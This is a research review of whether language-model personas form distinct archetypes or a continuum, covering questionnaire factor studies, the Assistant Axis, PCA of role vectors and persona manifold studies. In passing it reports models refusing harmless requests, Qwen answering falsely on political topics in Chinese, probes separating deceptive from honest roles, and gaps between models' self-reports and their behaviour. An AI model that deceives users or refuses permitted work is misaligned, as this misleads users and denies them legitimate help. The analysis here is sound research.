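*Form Without Function* (2026) concludes that an owner's identity has no measurable effect. It measured the overlap in topics between owners and agents, which was 1.9%, but this measure could easily miss a small correlation like the one Luo and colleagues found. The paper also found that 98% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. In *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, agents matched their declared personas weakly, and less as they interacted more. So an agent's public profile is a poor guide to what it does, whatever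 its private file contains.

Owners can also prompt their agents directly. Agents that run on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, so Li used irregular timing as a sign of human prompting. Among agents with at least five posts, 15% looked autonomous and 55% looked human-influenced. None of six viral phenomena, which included claims of consciousness and the promotion of cryptocurrency, started with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is indirect evidence, but these two topics are similar to those of the Existentialist and the Degen Trader, and the data cover the same weeks.

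*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel et al., 2026) followed 30,076 agents over nearly five months. Each agent's output became less varied and slightly more like the others'. In interviews and a survey, owners whose agents stayed distinctive tended to report giving them material from their own lives and interests. The study was observational and the interviews covered only 11 owners, but it suggests that much of the variety comes from people.

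Together, these studies mean we can't safely assume that the five Moltbook personas are characters language models tend towards by themselves. We don't yet know how much of the grouping the private files explain. A researcher could find out by running many agents with the same default file, clustering their posts and checking whether the same five groups appear.

### Questionnaires and factor analysis

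Researchers have borrowed a long-established method from psychology to find structure in the personalities of language models. Psychologists give many people a list of statements such as "I am the life of the party" and record how much each person agrees. Factor analysis then looks for statements whose ratings rise and fall together across people, and explains these patterns with a few underlying factors. In studies of humans, it often gives the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Factors are dimensions, so each person has a position on every factor rather than belonging to a type.

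Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, made the first thorough attempt to validate personality tests on models. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires. To simulate 1,250 respondents per model, they combined 50 short biographies ("My favorite food is mushroom ravioli") with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer scale. They then checked whether the two questionnaires gave similar scores for the same traits. The average correlation was about zero for the base versions of Llama 2, 0.82 for the two larger chat versions, and 0.90 for GPT-4o.

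These results show that post-trained models can play a person consistently across two tests. But the variation came from the biographies and wordings, so the scores are little evidence of which personality a model has when nobody assigns one. The study also didn't focus on whether the answers had the same five factors as human answers.

Later work mostly finds that the factors found in humans don't fit language models' answers. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) compared humans and models on two questionnaires. The human answers largely fitted the expected factors, while the models' answers showed no meaningful factor structure. The review *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion more generally about factor models developed for humans.

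*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work that did find factors matching the Big Five, using the probabilities models assign to adjectives such as "talkative". That may only mean that models have learned how people use these words, for example that talkative people are often called energetic. It doesn't show that the models have these traits themselves.

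Models may vary along different dimensions from humans. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension, which they called the Pinocchio dimension, accounted for 47% of the differences in questionnaire scores, and the next for only 12%. Models at one end agreed more readily with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and models at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. A model's apparent empathy or mindfulness may therefore depend largely on how readily it claims an inner life. Models from the same developer can be far apart on this dimension. Scores ranged from about −10 to 8, with GPT-5.4 at 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro at −10.3.

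For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The same factors reappeared when Contreras split the data in half, and none corresponded to a Big Five trait.

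Contreras then had people rate what the models wrote. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09. For guardedness, the trait that raters judged most reliably, it was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded. So a factor can be stable and replicable and still describe only how models talk about themselves. The DeepSeek-V3 map may have the same limitation, since it depends entirely on what a model wrote about its own feelings.

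Both studies also treat each model as one respondent. Their dimensions describe how one developer's Assistant differs from another's, but don't show which other characters a single model can produce. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) clustered models by their Big Five scores, but included only six models. Scores on two of the five traits also changed with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

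### From clusters to archetypes

A cluster is a set of outputs that lie close together under one embedding. Outputs can be close for many reasons besides a shared character, and the most common is probably a shared topic. Lai and colleagues point out that embedding distance responds to topic, genre, length and characteristic phrasing. Amin and colleagues add that it detects stance poorly. For example, a persona described as cautious would score well against posts that discuss caution at length, even if they argue against it. Posts about bitcoin by a reckless trader and a careful one may land in the same cluster, while one agent's posts about bitcoin and grief may land in different ones. To separate character from topic, a researcher can have a model discuss every topic in every role and check whether the outputs cluster by role or by topic.

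The clustering procedure can also create groups, because k-means returns k groups whatever the data look like. Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 contain no clusters, yet the silhouette score is 0.63 when k-means splits them into two halves and 0.56 when it splits them into five equal parts. Data without clusters in hundreds of dimensions would normally score far lower, so the 0.624 from Moltbook probably reflects some structure, though that structure may be only duplicated posts. Scores from the DeepSeek-V3 map are harder to interpret, because UMAP had already pulled neighbouring points together.

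The remedy is to run the whole procedure on data that have no clusters. A researcher can generate random points from a single cloud with the same average and spread as the real embeddings, then apply the same dimension reduction and criteria. If these points also form five groups with similar scores, the five groups found in the real data are not evidence about the model. Neither Bricknell nor Amin and colleagues report such a test.

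The question the model is asked can also affect the groups. A commenter on Bricknell's post suggested trying a very different question, such as "Describe your current processing state". If the clusters disappeared, the commenter wrote, the map would show "the interaction between conversation history and a self-report frame". The concern is reasonable, because when Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, the two rankings of the models were unrelated.

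A failure with one new question would not be decisive, however, because some questions give a persona little chance to show. Several varied questions would be a better test. Reusens and colleagues assigned personas to five models and tested them in surveys, essays, social media posts and chats. They scored inconsistency from 0, when every answer expressed the same trait, to 1, when the answers were evenly split. For Llama 3.3 70B, the score was 0.07 for happy and sad personas and 0.40 for political ones. Much of the political inconsistency came from questions on topics such as hobbies, which gave a model no occasion to express a political view.

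Changing the embedding model is an easier test. If five groups appear with one embedding and three quite different ones with another, the groups probably reflect how the first embedding represents text. Scores from an LLM judge for traits such as warmth or caution would be a useful third representation, since they depend less on topic.

The strongest test uses prompts that played no part in finding the groups. Bricknell held out half the conversations when training the classifier, but had already used all 1,000 to define the clusters. Predicting those labels shows that conversations and replies are related, but doesn't establish that the labels describe a character. An archetype should predict behaviour on unrelated tasks. If DeepSeek-V3 has a "sensual" persona, a conversation that brings it out should change how the model then answers a question about tax or a neighbour's lost wallet, compared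 with an equally long conversation about cooking.

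## Mapping personas in a model's activations

Researchers with access to a language model's weights can compare personas by the model's activations as well as by its text. Lu and colleagues did this for several hundred characters in three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. (The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.) Their method can show how these characters relate to one another and where the Assistant sits among them. Like the persona vector recipe, it can't discover a character that nobody has named.

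### Turning roles into vectors

The team developed a list of 275 roles with another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. The roles include occupations (editor, consultant), stock characters (jester, pirate) and nonhuman beings (ghost, hive, and egregore, a kind of group mind). Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role, plus 240 questions that the characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"

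Each of the three models answered every question under every prompt, giving 5 × 240 = 1,200 answers per role and 330,000 for the whole list. The models also answered the same questions with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself", and these answers represent the default Assistant.

An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the role answers. The team discarded those without any role-play and separated full role-play from partial role-play, in which the model still calls itself an AI. Each role got a vector for each of these two groups in which it had at least ten answers, so one role could have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

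Each vector is the average activation at the model's middle layer over the answers in its group. Because all roles were asked the same questions, differences of topic between them largely cancel out. They cancel less well for a role that only just passed the filter, because its vector may average only ten of 1,200 answers. The procedure gave 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

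### Principal component analysis

Each vector has thousands of coordinates, far too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which the vectors differ most. It first subtracts the average vector from all of them, which centres them on zero. The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors are most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest spread among those at right angles to the first, and so on.

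Suppose a model had only two activations and we had vectors for four roles: consultant (7, 6), reviewer (6, 7), pirate (3, 4) and ghost (4, 3). Subtracting their average, (5, 5), leaves (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). Each point's squared distance from the centre is 5, so the total is 20.

A point's position along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 is the sum of its coordinates divided by √2. The consultant and the reviewer are therefore both at 3/√2, or about 2.12, and the pirate and the ghost are both at about −2.12. The squares of these four positions add up to 18. Along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, the positions are about 0.71 or −0.71, and their squares add up to 2. No direction gives a sum larger than 18, so the first diagonal is the first component. It explains 18/20 = 90% of the variance, so a role's position along it keeps most of the information in its two coordinates.

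PCA doesn't attach a meaning to any component, so a researcher has to compare the roles at its two ends and name the difference. Here one end has two office workers and the other has two figures from stories, so we might call the component "realistic to fictional" or "dull to exciting". Lu and colleagues named their components this way.

### The components in three models

A few components account for most of the variance between role vectors. To reach 70%, Gemma needs 4 components, Qwen 8 and Llama 19.

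Activations from different models have different coordinates, so one can't compare their components directly. Lu and colleagues instead computed each role's loading on a component, which is the cosine similarity between the two, and correlated these loadings between models. On the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. The roles below are among the five most extreme at each end in Qwen and Llama.

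| Component | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | bohemian, trickster, exile ↔ evaluator, reviewer, consultant | ghost, hermit, bard ↔ tutor, reviewer, consultant | above 0.92 |
| Second | swarm, hive, egregore ↔ teenager, amateur, influencer | swarm, hive, egregore ↔ teenager, amateur, comedian | 0.89 |
| Third | caregiver, counselor, healer ↔ hacker, spy, robot | idealist, survivor, evangelist ↔ robot, mathematician, void | 0.56 |

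Lu and colleagues describe the first component as running from role-playing to Assistant-like. In these two models, they describe the second as running from collective to individual. They put question marks after their names for the third.

Only Gemma's first component matches those of Qwen and Llama. Its correlations with them on the second component are below 0.61, and its third component is almost unrelated to theirs. The paper names Gemma's second component "informal to systematic" and its third "solitary to relational", but these names may describe a different model, because the most extreme roles that the main text lists for the chat model are the ones an appendix lists for the base model. In the appendix, the chat model's third component has avatar and purist at one end and procrastinator and fool at the other. This closely resembles the second component in Qwen and Llama, so part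 of the mismatch may be in the order of the components rather than their content.

### The default Assistant and the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues projected the default Assistant's average activation onto each of the top ten components, and scaled each component so that the lowest role was at 0 and the highest at 1. The Assistant was only 0.03 from the edge on the first component. On the other nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest edge, where 0.50 is the middle. The Assistant is extreme only on the first component, which is the main reason to interpret that component as similarity to the Assistant.

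The role vectors closest to the default fit this reading. Generalist is among the five closest in all three models, and interpreter and synthesizer are each among the five closest in two. The furthest roles include fool, zealot and narcissist in Gemma and Llama, and poet, pirate and comedian in Qwen. The three Assistants differ somewhat in character. The traits closest to the default include calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and patient and diplomatic in Llama.

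These results led the team to define a direction that measures closeness to the Assistant without PCA. The Assistant Axis is a contrast vector, the difference between two averages:

Assistant Axis = mean(default Assistant activations) − mean(fully role-playing role vectors)

Researchers can compute the axis at any layer. Its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. This is a very close match in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the two directions are not identical. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and its square is about 0.5, so up to half of the axis's squared length at the middle layer may lie outside the first component. Anthropic says in its online summary that the axis "aligns with" the main direction of variation, whereas Beckmann and Butlin treat the two as the same.

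The difference matters because the first component doesn't always have this meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close predecessor of Llama 3.3 70B, it did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default Assistant was not at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the contrast vector for repeating the work on other models. In their preprint's abstract, they call the axis the leading component of persona space. In the abstract of the version they presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, they say only that the models have such an axis in their activation space, which fits the Llama 3.1 result better.

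Like every persona vector, the axis can be computed for any model and any list of roles, so being able to compute it isn't evidence that it is meaningful. That evidence must come from other results, such as its match with the first component or the effects of steering along it.

### A map of traits

Lu and colleagues made a second map from 240 traits, computing a vector for each with the persona vector method. This map is also low-dimensional. Four components explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven do in Llama.

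The first component runs from calm, methodical and conscientious to mercurial and edgy in Gemma and Qwen, and from diplomatic and supportive to petty and bitter in Llama. The second component separates literal or grounded traits from poetic and metaphorical ones in Qwen and Llama, and the third separates approachable traits from erudite ones. The models agree more on traits than on roles, since the correlation between any two models is at least 0.70 on all three components.

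Developers train the Assistant to be conscientious and calm, so Lu and colleagues take the first trait component as support for their reading of the first role component. The support is only partial, because the traits they highlight as closest to the Assistant Axis in Qwen (transparent, grounded and flexible) and furthest from it (enigmatic, subversive and dramatic) are not among Qwen's most extreme traits on the first trait component. "Grounded" is among the most extreme on the second. The axis seems to combine several kinds of trait.

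The first trait component could also reflect a general distinction between good and bad character. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* reports a PCA of 385 trait directions. The first component, which explains 37% of the variance, concerns intellectual refinement and competence, and the second, which explains 22%, concerns warmth. The paper compares them with the intellectual and social dimensions that psychologists found in 1968 in people's judgments of trait words. This PCA did not include the Assistant, but competence and warmth are traits people want in an assistant. So a component can look Assistant-like simply because it separates traits people like from traits they don't.

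### What else the first component could measure

The first role component may partly measure how fully the model was playing any role. There were only 275 roles, so at least 173 of them contributed two vectors to Gemma's map, one from "fully" role-playing answers and one from "somewhat" role-playing answers. The minimum is 188 for Qwen and 102 for Llama. In the "somewhat" answers, the model describes itself as an AI, as the default Assistant does. If every role contributed both vectors, PCA could find a strong component running from role-play to Assistant even when all the roles were equally unlike the Assistant.

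This is more of a concern for roles at the Assistant end. Lu and colleagues observed that models usually adopt roles such as researcher, debugger and lawyer while still identifying as an AI. A consultant may therefore be close to the Assistant because consultants and assistants have similar characters, because the model kept mentioning that it was an AI, or both. Using one vector per role, from full role-play only, would help separate these explanations, but it would exclude roles that the model rarely plays fully. The trait map avoids the problem because it has no "fully" and "somewhat" versions, and both halves of each subtraction come from instructed behaviour.

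The 70% of variance that four components explain is variance between averages of up to 1,200 answers. Averaging removes most of what distinguishes one answer from another, such as its subject and sentence structure. In 18,777 chatbot answers from LMSYS, a public collection of real chats, the same components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. That is not low, given that few users in these chats ask the model to play a character, but most of the variation between ordinary answers still lies outside persona space.

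### What a different list of roles changes

PCA finds the largest differences among the items it is given, so its results depend on the choice of items. Adding a worried parent at (8, 2) and a central bank at (2, 8) to the small example above leaves the average at (5, 5) and the first four roles where they were. But the squared distances from the average along the second diagonal now add up to 38, against 18 along the first. The second diagonal therefore becomes the first component, with 68% of the variance, and the contrast between office workers and storybook figures becomes the second, even though the model hasn't changed.

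Something similar happened in a real model, Qwen 3 32B, which Lu and colleagues had also mapped. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the same 240 questions but 75 social roles at five levels of scale, from individuals (a worried parent) through communities, organisations and institutions (a central bank governor) to nations and global bodies (the president of the World Bank). The first component now ran from small-scale to large-scale roles and explained 46% of the variance. Its cosine with a contrast vector between large-scale and small-scale roles was 0.98. The default Assistant was nearest to the third level, not at the edge.

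The same pattern appeared in three other models from the Qwen and Llama families. In the two smallest, the team also compared its scale direction with an Assistant Axis. The cosines were only 0.23 and 0.35, and removing the Assistant direction barely changed the order of the roles, so the first component was distinct from similarity to the Assistant.

Qin and colleagues chose their roles to differ in scale, so it is not surprising that scale was the first component. Five people who rated the roles without seeing the original labels largely agreed on the levels, but roles with a wider scope also tend to have more authority and to use more abstract, institutional language. The list also contains no ghosts or bards, so a component running from fantasy to office work was unlikely to appear. The study shows that the first component depends on the list of roles as much as on the model, but it doesn't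 show that the difference between the Assistant and the ghost is unimportant.

The study also helps to explain why Llama needed so many more components than Gemma and Qwen. One possible reason was that fewer of Llama's roles contributed two vectors, which would weaken a component based on the degree of role-play. But in the comparison of larger models, Qin and colleagues used one vector per role and no filter, and Llama was still the more complex model. They measured complexity with the participation ratio

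(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one component. If all the variance lies along one component, the ratio is 1, and if k components share it equally, the ratio is k. For the four roles in the small example, it is 20² / (18² + 2²), or about 1.2. It was 4.4 for Qwen 3 32B and 8.6 for Llama 3.1 70B. So the extra dimensions probably come from Llama itself, at least in part.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used much shorter lists in two small Llama models. One list had eight deceptive roles, such as spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as whistleblower and archivist. The first component separated the two groups cleanly and put the default Assistant near the honest one. That separation was again likely, since the list was made up of two opposed groups. But with no further training, the component also distinguished deceptive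 from honest answers in other datasets better than chance.

| List of roles | Main difference on the first component | Default Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 275 varied roles (Lu and colleagues) | fantastical or bohemian ↔ Assistant-like | at one end |
| 75 social roles (Qin and colleagues) | individual ↔ institutional | around the middle, or somewhat above it |
| 15 roles, deceptive or honest (Mahadik and Skapars) | deceptive ↔ honest | near the honest roles |

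The Assistant's position at the edge of the 275-role map also depends on the list, because the most extreme roles set the edges. If the list included several characters even more businesslike than the Assistant, such as a tax form's help text or an automated phone menu, the Assistant might fall well inside the range. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete, but argue that they must have captured important components because so few explain most of the variation. This argument is reasonable for the kinds of character on the list, but it provides little evidence about kinds that Claude Sonnet 4 left out. A stronger test would pool lists from several teams and from people working without a language model, then check which components still appear.

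The choice of layer seems to matter less. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) mapped another set of personas in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The personas ranked in a broadly similar order along the components across layers, with average rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.85.

### Character or wording

A model playing a bard answers a question about credit at work in different words from one playing an auditor, and their role vectors retain this difference in vocabulary. The first component could therefore partly reflect style, from literary to businesslike.

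Qin and colleagues tested this for their own component by giving the model a role and a question, then having it read the same fixed answer whatever the role. Any remaining difference between roles could not come from the words of the answer. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, the roles stayed in nearly the same order from small to large scale, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.96. But in a related experiment that also controlled for emotion and formality, scale explained much less of the variation during a fixed answer (4% in Qwen and 15% in Llama) than at the end of the role prompt (94% and 74%). The model's activations still distinguish the roles while it reads identical text, but only faintly, so the 275-role map needs the same test.

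Some evidence suggests that style forms part of the Assistant Axis. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed the axis in Qwen 3 32B and applied the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a direction makes a model more likely to produce. The Assistant end favoured nouns such as "recommendations" and "policies", while Chinese literary terms dominated the other end. This is consistent with a contrast between an adviser's prose and a storyteller's, but the axis could also reflect a difference in character, since advisers and storytellers differ in both.

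### Smaller samples and other languages

Yoo and colleagues also provide the closest replication so far. They picked 30 of the 275 roles and 50 of the 240 questions at random and computed the Assistant Axis for English. Its cosine similarity with the published axis was 0.964. Two runs with their own settings had a similarity of 0.969 with each other, so 0.964 is about as close a match as the small sample could have produced.

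Much of this stability comes from averaging. Averaging 30 randomly chosen roles shrinks their individual peculiarities by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, and leaves mostly what the roles have in common. But both versions draw on the same list of roles, so the result doesn't show what the axis would look like with a different list. It also applies only to the contrast vector, not the components.

The language made a much larger difference. Yoo and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, translate the prompts and questions into 30 other languages, and computed an axis for each. The cosine with the English axis averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.89, so random variation can't account for most of the gap. Languages with more text on the web tended to have axes closer to the English one. Nobody checked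 the translations by hand, and poor translations could have lowered the figures for rarer languages. The model being studied also fully adopted its role in only 38% of answers in those languages, compared with 82% in the most widely used ones.

Neither explanation works well for Chinese, which is plentiful on the web and presumably made up much of Qwen's training data, since Qwen's developer is a Chinese company. The Chinese axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, the lowest of any widely used language. It was also the longest of all 31, which means the default Assistant and the average role were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese-speaking Assistant may have an extra rule-following component, because Qwen models refuse or answer falsely on some political topics in Chinese. They could not test this without Qwen's training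 data.

The method requires access to activations, so all these maps come from open models, none with more than 70 billion weights. Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's mode for reasoning at length before it answers. They note that none of their three models was a frontier model, and that the Assistant may look different in larger models, reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

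## Whether personas form separate types or a continuum

If archetypes are real groupings, many personas should fall into each one and few should fall between them. A space with few dimensions doesn't necessarily contain such groups. Height and weight, for example, form a two-dimensional space, but no gap separates short people from tall ones.

### Axes, clusters and curved surfaces

Suppose a researcher plots 300 personas by warmth and formality. If the points fill the plot evenly, the two axes are enough to describe the personas, and "friendly adviser" is just a name for one corner. If the points form three tight groups with almost no points between them, the groups are candidate archetypes.

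The points could also lie along a curve, such as the half circle from (1, 0) through (0, 1) to (−1, 0). PCA would find two components, although the distance along the curve is enough to specify a persona's position. The two ends are 2 apart in a straight line and π apart along the curve. The midpoint of the straight line, (0, 0), is empty, but this gap is not a boundary between types, because the two ends are connected by a series of personas that each resemble the last.

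If personas vary along continuous axes, a description halfway between two personas should produce behaviour about halfway between theirs. If personas form clusters, a model given that description should behave like one group or the other, and the gap between the groups should remain when researchers write new personas to fill it. If personas lie on a curved surface, distance along a chain of similar personas should predict differences in behaviour better than straight-line distance does. These structures can combine, because a curved surface can have crowded and empty parts.

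### A curved surface with crowded and sparse regions

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) looked for a curved surface in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each model played about 2,000 personas and answered 40 questions, such as what to do with an envelope of cash found in a hotel hallway. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each answer, subtracted those of the same model with no persona, and averaged the differences over the questions.

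They then estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface itself. The half circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, even though it takes up two dimensions of the plot. One of their two estimators measures how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a plane. In 20 dimensions, increasing the radius by 10% multiplies the number by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. The other estimator counts the directions in which a neighbourhood varies more than random noise would. The two estimators gave similar results, with 15 to 17 dimensions for Mistral, 17 to 20 for Qwen and 20 to 23 for Llama.

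These figures are well above the five dimensions of the Big Five, but we can't tell from them whether personas form separate types. Three separate discs on a sheet of paper are just as two-dimensional as the whole sheet. Having many dimensions also makes gaps between personas hard to interpret. Splitting each of 20 directions in half gives about a million cells, so 2,000 personas leave almost all of them empty, whether or not the model has types.

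Xu and colleagues also measured curvature. For two neighbouring personas a distance d apart, imagine sand spread evenly over the nearest neighbours of the first. Let W be the average distance one must carry the sand to cover the neighbours of the second instead, by the most efficient route. The curvature is

1 − W/d

If d is 10 and W is 8, the curvature is 0.2, and the two neighbourhoods are closer together than the personas themselves. If W is 12, the curvature is −0.2, and the neighbourhoods are farther apart than the personas. Professional roles such as teachers, doctors and engineers tended to have positive curvature and form dense groups. Fictional characters had negative curvature and were scattered.

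This pattern might only mean that the list contained many similar professionals. To check, Xu and colleagues sorted the personas into five bands by local density and compared the types within each band. The difference in curvature remained in every band (p < 0.001). This controls for crowding, but not for how the team chose the personas. They took 1,500 from PersonaHub, a synthetic collection that covers professions and demographic groups. The other 500 were literary characters from a second dataset, and the team favoured those with rare combinations of traits, who are likely to be unlike one another.

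The control also found a correlation of only 0.08 between density and curvature in Llama. This is puzzling because the two should be clearly correlated if professionals are densely packed with positive curvature and fictional characters are sparse with negative curvature. Xu and colleagues call the correlation non-significant, although for 2,000 independent personas it would be about 3.6 standard errors from zero. A better test would describe professionals and fictional characters in the same format and include eccentric engineers and ordinary fictional neighbours.

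The evidence from behaviour is more useful. Xu and colleagues tested whether activations could predict which of two personas behaves more like a third. In Llama, predictions from straight-line distance were correct 62.1% of the time and those from distance along the surface 68.2%, where chance is 50%. Weighting some directions more than others, which requires no curvature, accounted for 2 to 2.5 points of that gain. Activations predicted behaviour only modestly by either measure, even though the comparisons were easy. The wrong answer was always at least three times as far from the third persona in behaviour as the right one.

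The team also steered models to points between two personas. For the pairs where the surface bends most, Llama's replies at each point were more consistent with one another along the curved path (average similarity 0.72) than along the straight one (0.58). So the model can produce coherent characters between many of these personas, which favours a continuum. The existence of a path is weaker evidence, because the researchers linked each persona in Llama to about 110 neighbours. Any group smaller than that would have links to personas outside it, even across a wide gap.

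Prompted characters may be the wrong place to look for types. Beckmann and Butlin argue that roles are shallow profiles on top of a few deeper personas, so a model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. They cite experiments in which convincing historical roles left a model's internal representation of what is true largely unchanged, while emergent misalignment changed it more broadly. If they are right, roles could vary smoothly while the deeper personas remain separate.

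### What distances leave out

Groups can also exist without showing up in the distances between activations. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, wrote 30 personas by hand and ran 600 fifteen-turn conversations in each of three models. They tried to identify the persona from the activations in two ways. One was a linear classifier that learned a weighting of the coordinates for each persona. The other took a vote among the ten most similar activations, measured by cosine similarity. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random example of a persona above a random example of another persona, so 0.5 is chance.

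In Llama, the classifier scored 0.97 and cosine similarity 0.77. The classifier also scored higher in the other two models, at 0.73 and 0.80 against 0.56 and 0.57 for cosine similarity. Keeping only the ten directions most useful to the classifier raised cosine similarity to 0.91 in Llama, while keeping the first ten principal components instead lowered it to 0.75. The directions along which activations vary most are therefore not the ones that best distinguish personas, and clustering on raw distances or the first few components could miss them. This is less of a problem for role vectors, which average out much of the unrelated variation.

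However, a classifier could tell 30 personas apart even if they were spaced evenly along a continuum, so its success does not show that they are separate types. The test conversations also had the same persona prompts and topics as the training conversations, so the classifier may have succeeded partly by recognising the wording of the prompts.

The gains levelled off at 10 to 20 dimensions, which may reflect how the researchers built the personas. They combined two values of formality, two of expertise, five of emotion and five of domain, so the personas can differ in 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10 independent ways. With more attributes, the gains might level off later.

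Even one persona can involve many directions. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* describes a method that trains a linear classifier to distinguish prompts with a persona instruction from prompts without it. It removes the direction w that the classifier used, by multiplying the activations by

P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²

and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats these steps until the classifier does no better than chance. This took 18 to 23 directions per persona in Llama 3 8B and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B.

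These counts probably overstate how complex the personas are. In Llama, writing only in capitals took 22 directions and adopting an Indian identity took 20, although the second is surely the richer character. For a persona that uses emojis, the first direction gave an average of 9.5 emojis, and all 22 gave 13.5. The later directions increasingly removed information about the content of the answer. Yet the directions did not capture everything, because non-linear classifiers still detected the personas in Llama with 63% to 79% accuracy after the researchers removed every direction. Storing personas partly on a curved surface would explain this result, but so would other non-linear arrangements.

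### When richer descriptions bring personas closer

One might expect more detailed personas to be further apart. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found the opposite and called it persona manifold collapse. They started with personas defined by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. In the chat version of Qwen-72B, the average distance between personas went from 14.38 to 7.55, 6.33 and finally 5.90. (A figure caption gives later values of 9.79 and 5.41, but only the table's values match the 59% fall in the text.)

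| Model | Age and gender | All five attributes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, chat | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen-72B, chat | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, chat | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |

Convergence on a type could explain this, but so could dilution. Suppose a persona's activation is the average of one vector per attribute, and two random personas differ by a similar amount in each attribute, in unrelated directions. With m attributes, the distance between them is proportional to √m/m, or 1/√m. Going from two attributes to five would then reduce the distance by about 37% (√(2/5) ≈ 0.63) without any pull towards a type. The distance didn't fall by more than that in any of the base models.

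Distances between personas shrink more in the chat models, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues take as a sign that post-training makes the collapse worse. But in each pair in the table, the chat model's personas start much further apart than the base model's and end up about as far apart. Post-training seems to have spread the simple personas out rather than squeezed the detailed ones together.

Longer prompts alone don't explain the fall. The team rewrote the same personas at lengths from 12 to 2,050 tokens. In Qwen-72B, the distance was 9.9 for a bare table of attributes and 13.1 to 15.4 for the other versions, and it was largest for the longest prompts. Paraphrasing made little difference.

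Neither control rules out the effect of shared text. The researchers assembled the prompts from stock paragraphs, so the prompt for every female persona opens with the same paragraph about living as a female in contemporary society, and the paragraph for men differs by only a few words. Two personas with the same education share another paragraph. A useful control would add paragraphs unrelated to character, such as descriptions of the weather, and vary them as much as the attribute paragraphs.

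The evidence fits dilution better than convergence on a type. Convergence would mean that personas approach a particular point, and the distances between them can't show whether they do. A further test could measure whether personas built from quite different attributes approach the same point, such as the default Assistant. The effect also varied with the attributes. In Qwen-72B, ten personas built from attribute combinations that the team had identified as stable were 15.78 apart on average, compared with 5.88 for ten built from unstable combinations.

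### Layers and overlapping viewpoints

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) had three chat models read first-person statements instead of playing characters. The statements covered 14 personas: five ethical theories, four political views and the Big Five traits. For each persona, the researchers compared statements that matched it with statements that did not. The models' internal representations of the two groups were furthest apart in the final third of the layers.

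In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the silhouette scores for the five personality traits were about 0.8, up from between 0.50 and 0.64 in the early layers. This suggests two distinct groups per trait. But the researchers kept only statements that another language model had labelled with at least 85% confidence. This filter removes lukewarm statements, which would fill a gap between the groups.

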